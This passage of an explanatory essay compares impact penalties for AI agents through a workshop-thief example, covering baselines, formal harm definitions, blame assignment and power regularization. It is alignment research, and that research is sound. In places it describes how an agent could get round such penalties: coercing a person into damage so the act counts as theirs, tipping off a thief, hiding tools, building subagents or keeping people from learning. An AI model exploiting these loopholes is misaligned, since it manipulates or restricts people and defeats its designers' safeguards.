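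Yang and colleagues studied assistants that served only the user, which gives some idea of what a weight of 0 does to a harmless person. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would be beside a reference assistant, such as one that moves at random. They proved that he ends up worse off whenever he loses more in total from actions that help the user at his expense than he gains from everything else the assistant does. Each loss can be small, because an assistant that gets slightly in someone's way a hundred times can do as much damage as one that locks him in a room. A weight of 0 gives the assistant no reason to stop.

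A person who can check each case may do better than a weight fixed in advance. When the reviewer in *The Helpful Agent Problem* answered throughout, agents did no favours in 100 tasks, and those that needed a change passed 93% of their tasks, up from 54% when the reviewer answered only at the start. But that reviewer was a script that approved only harmless changes, whereas a person will sometimes get it wrong, such as an owner whose robot wakes him at night to ask about a man at the door.

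## Changing the comparison point and assigning responsibility

A designer who doesn't want to decide how much a thief counts can leave everyone's weight at 1 and change the baseline. Under the negative-change rule, the robot left the workshop open because the baseline was the open workshop, where the owner already had 2 and the thief 8. The designer could instead use a world in which nobody steals as the baseline.

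### A world in which nobody steals

In that world the owner has 10 and the thief has 0. The rule still caps each person's contribution at the baseline, so the scores are

$$\text{lock}=\min(10,10)+\min(0,0)-1=9$$

$$\text{leave open}=\min(2,10)+\min(8,0)=2$$

Stopping the thief is now rewarded, so the robot locks the door. The thief's gain counts as 0 however large it is, which also removes the problem of units. The robot locks the door whenever the owner's loss outweighs the downside of acting. When the thief might not come, the robot is exactly as cautious as the owner would be. An absolute-change penalty also leads the robot to lock the door, because the theft changes two people's returns by 8 each, while locking the door changes nobody's. The expected sum and the options count have no baseline to change, so this repair doesn't work for them.

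The thief also keeps his protection against gratuitous damage. A negative weight got the robot to lock the door under this rule, but it also made smashing the thief's windscreen worthwhile. Here are the same four choices under both repairs:

| What the robot does | Thief's return | Score with a weight of −0.2 | Score with a no-theft baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Locks the door | 0 | 1.0 | 9 |
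| Smashes the windscreen | −2 | 1.4 | −1 |
| Does both | −10 | 2.0 | −2 |

The protection has a gap when a thief gets away with the tools. He is then 8 above his baseline, so the robot could destroy up to 8 worth of his property without any penalty.

The new baseline also works for the guard. If recovering stolen goods earns a reward of 10, keeping them from the thief scores 10 and handing them back to the thief scores 10 − 8 − 1 = 1, so the guard has no reason to return them. The guard also closes the door after an errand, since closing it scores 9 and leaving it open scores 2.

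It even separates the diner from the saboteur, which the future-task method couldn't do. If the reference agent is in a world where nobody takes or breaks other people's things, the diner still eats his own sandwich, so the real agent gets no credit for snatching it. The machine also still works in that world, so the real agent gets the full 0.9 for stopping the saboteur.

This all depends on someone telling the robot what counts as theft, including who owns the tools and who may borrow them. The robot also has to know what the thief would do if he didn't steal. The scores above assume that he would go home with nothing. If he would have earned 5 honestly, his baseline is 5, and leaving the door open scores 2 + 5 = 7. Locking still scores 9, provided that the thief goes home when he is locked out. If he could have earned more than 7, the robot would leave the door open, even though higher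 honest earnings are an odd reason to let someone steal.

The robot also gains an interference incentive, though one that the designer wants. Thefts it fails to prevent now count against it, so even a robot with no task would go and lock the door.

The robot has a reason to prevent losses to anyone the baseline covers. If the baseline covers everyone on the street, even a robot assigned to mop a floor has a reason to patrol the street. Suppose the robot can prevent a theft that would cause a loss of 8 by shutting a gate. Shutting it lowers the robot's reward by 1 and forces 20 passers-by to take a detour, a loss of 0.3 each. The total loss is 7 if the robot shuts the gate and 8 if the gate stays open, so the robot shuts it. The penalty counts the losses to harmless bystanders in full, but a large enough theft outweighs them.

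### What a definition of harm can supply

Philosophers have long needed something like the no-theft world to distinguish harming people from merely failing to benefit them. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, build it into a formal definition. They give each person a default utility, d, which is roughly how well off that person should be by default. An action that leads to outcome o harms someone if two conditions hold:

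- The person's utility in o is below d.
- Taking this action rather than some alternative causes o rather than another outcome, o′, in which the person is better off.

In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so a plain comparison of the two outcomes implies that Batman harmed him. If the default is that Robin gets no clubs, he is no worse off than the default, so Batman hasn't harmed him. But if Batman is a professional golfer, Robin is his caddy, and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every season, the default plausibly includes the clubs, and keeping them would then harm Robin.

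The locked-out thief is in Robin's position. If the default is 0, locking the door fails to benefit him but doesn't harm him. An apprentice who has borrowed the tools every evening for years is more like the caddy, so locking him out could count as harm.

*Quantifying Harm* extends the definition to amounts. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) sets the size of a harm at

$$\max\big(0,\;\min(d,\,u(o'))-u(o)\big)$$

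where u is the person's utility. If diners customarily tip 20%, the default for a waiter is 0.2. A customer who leaves 10% then harms him by 0.1, even if that customer had considered leaving 50%. In the workshop, with defaults of 10 for the owner and 0 for the thief, leaving the door open harms the owner by min(10, 10) − 2 = 8, and locking it harms the thief by min(0, 8) − 0 = 0. Subtracting these harms and the cost of 1 gives −8 for leaving the door open and −1 for locking it. The gap of 7 is the same as between the scores of 9 and 2 above.

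A definition of harm offers a principled way to state the no-theft baseline, but it doesn't say what the defaults should be. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing them and consider it an advantage that people can disagree about them. A missing tip harms a waiter in the United States but may not harm one in a European country where nobody expects a tip. The two cases are otherwise identical, so the formula needs the local custom as an input.

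The definition also lets a failure to act count as a cause. This seems right for a guard, whose job is to prevent thefts, but harsh for a robot that only mops. One could lower the owner's default to 2 for the mopping robot, so that ignoring the thief no longer counts as harm. But then the robot could break the tools itself and that wouldn't count as harm either, because the owner would still have 2.

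Comparing against a default action avoids that problem in some cases. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken some standard action. It then subtracts the expected shortfall, multiplied by a weight λ, from the agent's utility. The standard action might be giving a placebo in the case of a medicine, or following normal clinical policy in the case of a negligent doctor. For a mop it could be to carry on mopping, and for a guard it could be to lock up.

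Applying each default to both people in the workshop gives the following harms:

| Default | Harm from locking | Harm from leaving open |
|---|---|---|
| Action: leave the door open | 8 to the thief | 0 |
| Action: lock up | 0 | 8 to the owner |
| Utility: owner 10, thief 0 | 0 | 8 to the owner |

The top row repeats the original failure, because an idle robot leaves the door open. The default has to be the action a decent guard would take.

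Even then, Beckers and colleagues object that if harm is measured against a default action, an agent can never do harm by taking that action. They think a doctor harms a patient by prescribing a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction, even if the doctor followed the guidelines. A guard that locks up as usual could likewise trap the apprentice inside overnight. The measured harm is 0 if locking up is the default action, but above 0 if the apprentice's default utility includes going home, so default utilities protect this bystander better.

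### Blame for everything, or only for one's own choices

Another fix leaves the concept of theft out of the baseline and changes which effects the robot is held responsible for. If the thief chose to take the tools, perhaps the theft should count against him and not the robot.

Alexander Turner explored this in 2018 while trying to fix an impact measure called whitelisting, which allowed only listed kinds of change to objects. He found that the measure also applied to changes that people made. He called an agent "clingy" if it stops both itself and other people from having certain effects. The office robot that would guard a colleague's sandwich is clingy.

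An inaction baseline removes some of this clinginess. But suppose the agent pushes a vase to the left, and a person who previously couldn't reach it decides to break it. The vase would be intact if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalised for the person's decision. It therefore has a reason to stop people from reacting to what it does.

Turner's alternative goes through the agent's plan one step at a time. At each step it compares acting with stopping there, and in both cases it assumes people behave as they would in response to the full plan. The agent is responsible for an effect if the effect depends on its action at that step and actually happens in the end. Pushing a vase off a table and then catching it therefore counts as no effect. Assuming the agent could predict everyone perfectly, Turner concluded that it would be responsible for its own effects and would leave other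 people responsible for theirs.

If the agent is penalized only for damage attributed to it, it no longer has a reason to police people, but it can get someone else to do the damage. For example, it might threaten a person until he breaks a vase, which would count as his doing. Turner saw a continuum between designs in which the agent gains by depriving others of their freedom and designs that assume it can't corrupt them.

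An example with a thief shows what each position means. The penalty is 8 whenever the tools disappear from the workshop, and we ignore everyone's returns for now.

| What the robot answers for | A thief takes the tools unprompted | The owner takes his tools home | The robot tells a thief where the tools are, and he takes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Changes that wouldn't have happened if it had been idle | 0 | 0 | 8 |
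| Only its own effects, excluding other people's choices | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the robot is penalized for every change, it gains by stopping the thief, because locking the door loses 1 instead of 8. But it also locks the door when the owner wants to take his tools home. When the robot is penalized only for its own effects, stopping the thief is neutral, and the owner can come and go. However, the robot can now avoid a penalty by using the thief. If it earns 3 for clearing the bench, it gets 3 − 8 = −5 by throwing the tools away, but 3 by telling a thief where they are.

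In the middle row, the robot incurs a penalty for a theft that it invited, but not for thefts that have nothing to do with it. This seems a sensible compromise, but the robot also incurs a penalty for innocent reactions to what it does. If it tidies the tools and the owner then notices how many he has and sells them, the penalty is 8. A robot that expected this would do better to hide the tools from him.

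One reader doubted that holding an agent responsible for people's reactions would lead it to immobilise them, because immobilising people is also a large effect. The reader suggested that the agent might just learn not to influence people unduly. That is plausible when the penalty covers effects on people, but in the example above the agent only needs to hide some tools, which is a very small effect.

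None of this fixes a penalty that counts the thief's returns. Locking the door directly causes the thief's loss of 8, whereas the owner's loss is caused by the thief. A decrease-only penalty restricted to the robot's own effects therefore gives −8 − 1 = −9 for locking the door and 0 for leaving it open. The robot is still penalised for stopping the thief, and the owner's loss, the one reason it might have had to prevent the theft, no longer counts.

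Better definitions of causation do help when the robot and the thief might both destroy the same thing. If a thief is about to take the tools, a robot that smashes them first leaves the owner no worse off than an idle robot would have. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to attack, killing the people the rebels would have killed. Their test can hold fixed facts that actually occurred, such as the rebels never reaching the camp, when working out what would have happened without the bombing. The refugees would have lived, so the drone harmed them. By the same reasoning, the robot harmed the owner, because the thief never took the tools and the owner would have kept them if the robot hadn't smashed them.

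They also have a stricter notion of harm, which excludes cases where the alternative was worse. Suppose the robot breaks a window worth 1 to the owner because that is the only way to reach the thief, and the owner ends with 9. If the window were intact and the thief still got nothing, the owner would have had 10, so the robot harmed him by their basic definition. But leaving the window alone would have left him with 2, so the harm isn't strict. If the robot could have used its key instead, the owner could have kept all 10, and the harm is strict. A designer who wants a guard robot to break a window when necessary would do better to penalise only strict harm.

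### Dividing a penalty among robots

Most of the practical work on responsibility concerns robots that get in each other's way. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies teams whose members cause little or no damage alone but cause damage together. For instance, one warehouse robot can carry a large shelf down a narrow corridor without causing problems, but several doing so at once block the way for human workers.

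Each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor then estimates the joint penalty, $R_N$, and divides it among the robots. To find robot i's share, the monitor asks how low the penalty could have been if the features that i controls had been different, such as the size of its shelf, with everything else unchanged:

$$b_i=\tfrac12\Big(R_N^*+\epsilon+R_N(s)-\min_{s'}R_N(s')\Big),\qquad B_i=\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R_N(s)$$

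Here $R_N^*$ is the largest possible joint penalty, ε is a tiny constant, and $B_i$ is robot i's blame. The minimum is taken over the alternatives robot i can reach. The robots then plan again, putting their tasks first and their share of the penalty second.

In a test with two small wheeled robots, 40.3% of the states they encountered involved side effects when they planned without any correction. A version of the method that also learned to predict blame in new situations reduced this to 10.3%. An adaptation of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' considerate reward did worse than no correction, at 46.8%. The researchers attribute this to the team's small size, which made the penalties smaller and each robot less cautious. In simulations with up to 100 robots, their methods reduced side effects more than the alternatives.

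The method assumes that the robots cooperate, so a thief is outside its scope. He does damage alone, and he won't change his plan just because a monitor assigns him some blame. The formula still gives an idea of how blame might be divided. Let the joint penalty be 8 when the tools are gone and 0 otherwise. The thief could have reduced it to 0 by going home, and a guard could have done so by locking the door. Ignoring ε, each has b = ½(8 + 8) = 8, so each gets half the blame, or 4.

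A design that simply subtracted blame from the reward would reward stopping the thief, since locking the door loses only 1. In Rustagi and Saisubramanian's version, the task takes priority over reducing side effects, so the guard would lock the door only if the designer allowed it to give up 1 point of task reward to reduce them.

Suppose there is also a bystander who couldn't have changed the outcome. The term $R_N^*$ gives him b = ½(8 + 0) = 4, so he gets 1.6 of the blame and the guard's share falls to 3.2. Adding more bystanders reduces the guard's share further. With 13 of them, it is 8 × 8/68, or about 0.94, which is less than the cost of locking the door, so the guard would let the thief in. A designer could avoid this by leaving out anyone who couldn't have changed the outcome, but would still have to decide that the joint penalty should cover a theft but not the owner's trip home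 with his tools.

### Penalising the power of others

The penalties so far have mostly tried to preserve what people can do. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, go the other way and penalise an agent for leaving others with too much power over it. They define the power of agent j over agent i as the amount by which j could reduce i's expected return by acting as harmfully as possible for one step:

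$$\text{power}(i,j\mid s,\pi)=\big(r+\mathbb{E}[U_i(s')]\big)-\min_{a_j}\big(r_{a_j}+\mathbb{E}[U_i(s'_{a_j})]\big)$$

The first term is what agent i gets if everyone behaves as expected. The second is what i gets if agent j briefly switches to its worst action, $a_j$. Agent i then maximises its task return minus λ times the power others hold over it, added up over time.

In the simplest example, an agent gets 3 by trusting its partner, but the partner could reduce that to 0. The agent can instead defend itself and get a guaranteed 2. Trusting is worth 3 − 3λ and defending is worth 2, so the agent defends itself when λ is above 1/3.

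Li and Dennis apply the penalty in every state. If it applied only at the start, an agent would become less cautious after its partner's first hostile act, because the calculation accounts for only one such act. The agent might stop the first attack and then give its partner the means to attack again.

The paper tests two ways to train agents. Sample Based Power Regularization occasionally replaces a partner's action with a hostile one during training, so that the agent learns from the results. Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM) calculates the possible damage at every step and subtracts it from the reward. PRIM needs a simulator that it can reset to try the hostile action, but it works better than the sample-based method when λ is very small.

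The tests used a cooking game in which two agents make different soups. They can share a nearby pot or use private ones further away. In the fastest arrangement, one agent uses the shared pot, where the other could ruin its soup by adding one wrong ingredient. In a second version, the ingredients are chemicals, and mixing them causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. The table gives averages at the end of training, with power rounded.

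| Game and training | Task reward | Power over each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Soup, task reward only | 104.9 | 217 and 204 |
| Soup, hostile samples | 94.2 | 118 and 71 |
| Soup, PRIM | 94.4 | 86 and 77 |
| Explosion, task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 and 242,364 |
| Explosion, hostile samples | 105.0 | 297,351 and 78,370 |
| Explosion, PRIM | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |

PRIM reduced the task reward by about a tenth and almost eliminated the danger of an explosion. Training on hostile samples didn't bring the danger that low, at least with the ordinary adversary, because at λ = 0.0001 the agents rarely saw a hostile action. Most results come from five runs. All the agents shared the same reward and no partner had hostile goals of its own, so this is evidence about accidents and sudden betrayals in a cooperative team.

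In the workshop, suppose the robot's return includes the owner's, and the robot expects a visitor to behave. With the door open, the owner's return is 10, but the visitor could reduce it to 2, so the visitor has a power of 8. Locking the door removes that power and lowers the robot's return by 1. The robot therefore locks the door when 8λ > 1, or λ > 1/8.

A visitor whom the robot already expects to steal has no power by this measure, because the owner's expected return is already 2, the lowest the visitor can make it. The power term therefore neither encourages nor discourages locking out a known thief, and the robot does so only because its task return includes the owner's loss. A penalty on power adds a reward for stopping unexpected attackers, a case that most other penalties handle badly.

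The honest visitor gets locked out because of what he could do, even if he would never do it. The cooking agents had a gentler option. Each could reduce the other's power by moving to its own pot, and neither had a way to restrain the other. A robot that could either store the tools safely or keep visitors out would choose whichever lost it less reward, because the penalty doesn't count what visitors lose.

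### The apprentice who gets too good

A broader penalty on other people's abilities came up in a discussion of a different loophole. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* examines how an agent can get around an impact penalty by building another agent. Attainable utility preservation counts only the agent's own abilities, so an agent that wants to pursue some auxiliary goal could build and release a helper slightly worse at it than itself. The agent's own ability would hardly change, but a capable machine would now be pursuing the goal.

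A reader suggested removing the comparison with doing nothing, so that the penalty would apply to the attainable value itself. The same reader objected that the agent would then have a reason to stop any person nearby from becoming too good at the goal, because the penalty doesn't distinguish between a person and a helper that the agent built.

This is because an auxiliary reward usually depends on the state of the world, not on who brought it about. If the goal is to have many widgets, an apprentice who learns to make them raises the value just as a second robot would. If the value is 5 before he reads the manual and 9 afterwards, the robot avoids a penalty of 4 by hiding the manual. Turner agreed that the change would stop people from pursuing the goal if the reward depended on the full state of the world, but thought the change might be a decent idea if the agent could observe only part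 of that state.

The same penalty would reward stopping a thief whenever one of the auxiliary goals was something he was getting better at, such as emptying the workshop. It would also reward holding back the apprentice, or anyone else who was learning something, which makes it the worst for harmless people among the fixes that don't change the weights.

Li and Dennis's measure is narrower because it counts only the power to reduce somebody's return. An apprentice who learns to paint widgets a nicer colour gains no such power, but many useful skills do increase it. An apprentice who learns to service the machine learns which part to remove to stop it working, so the robot would have a reason to keep him away from that lesson too.
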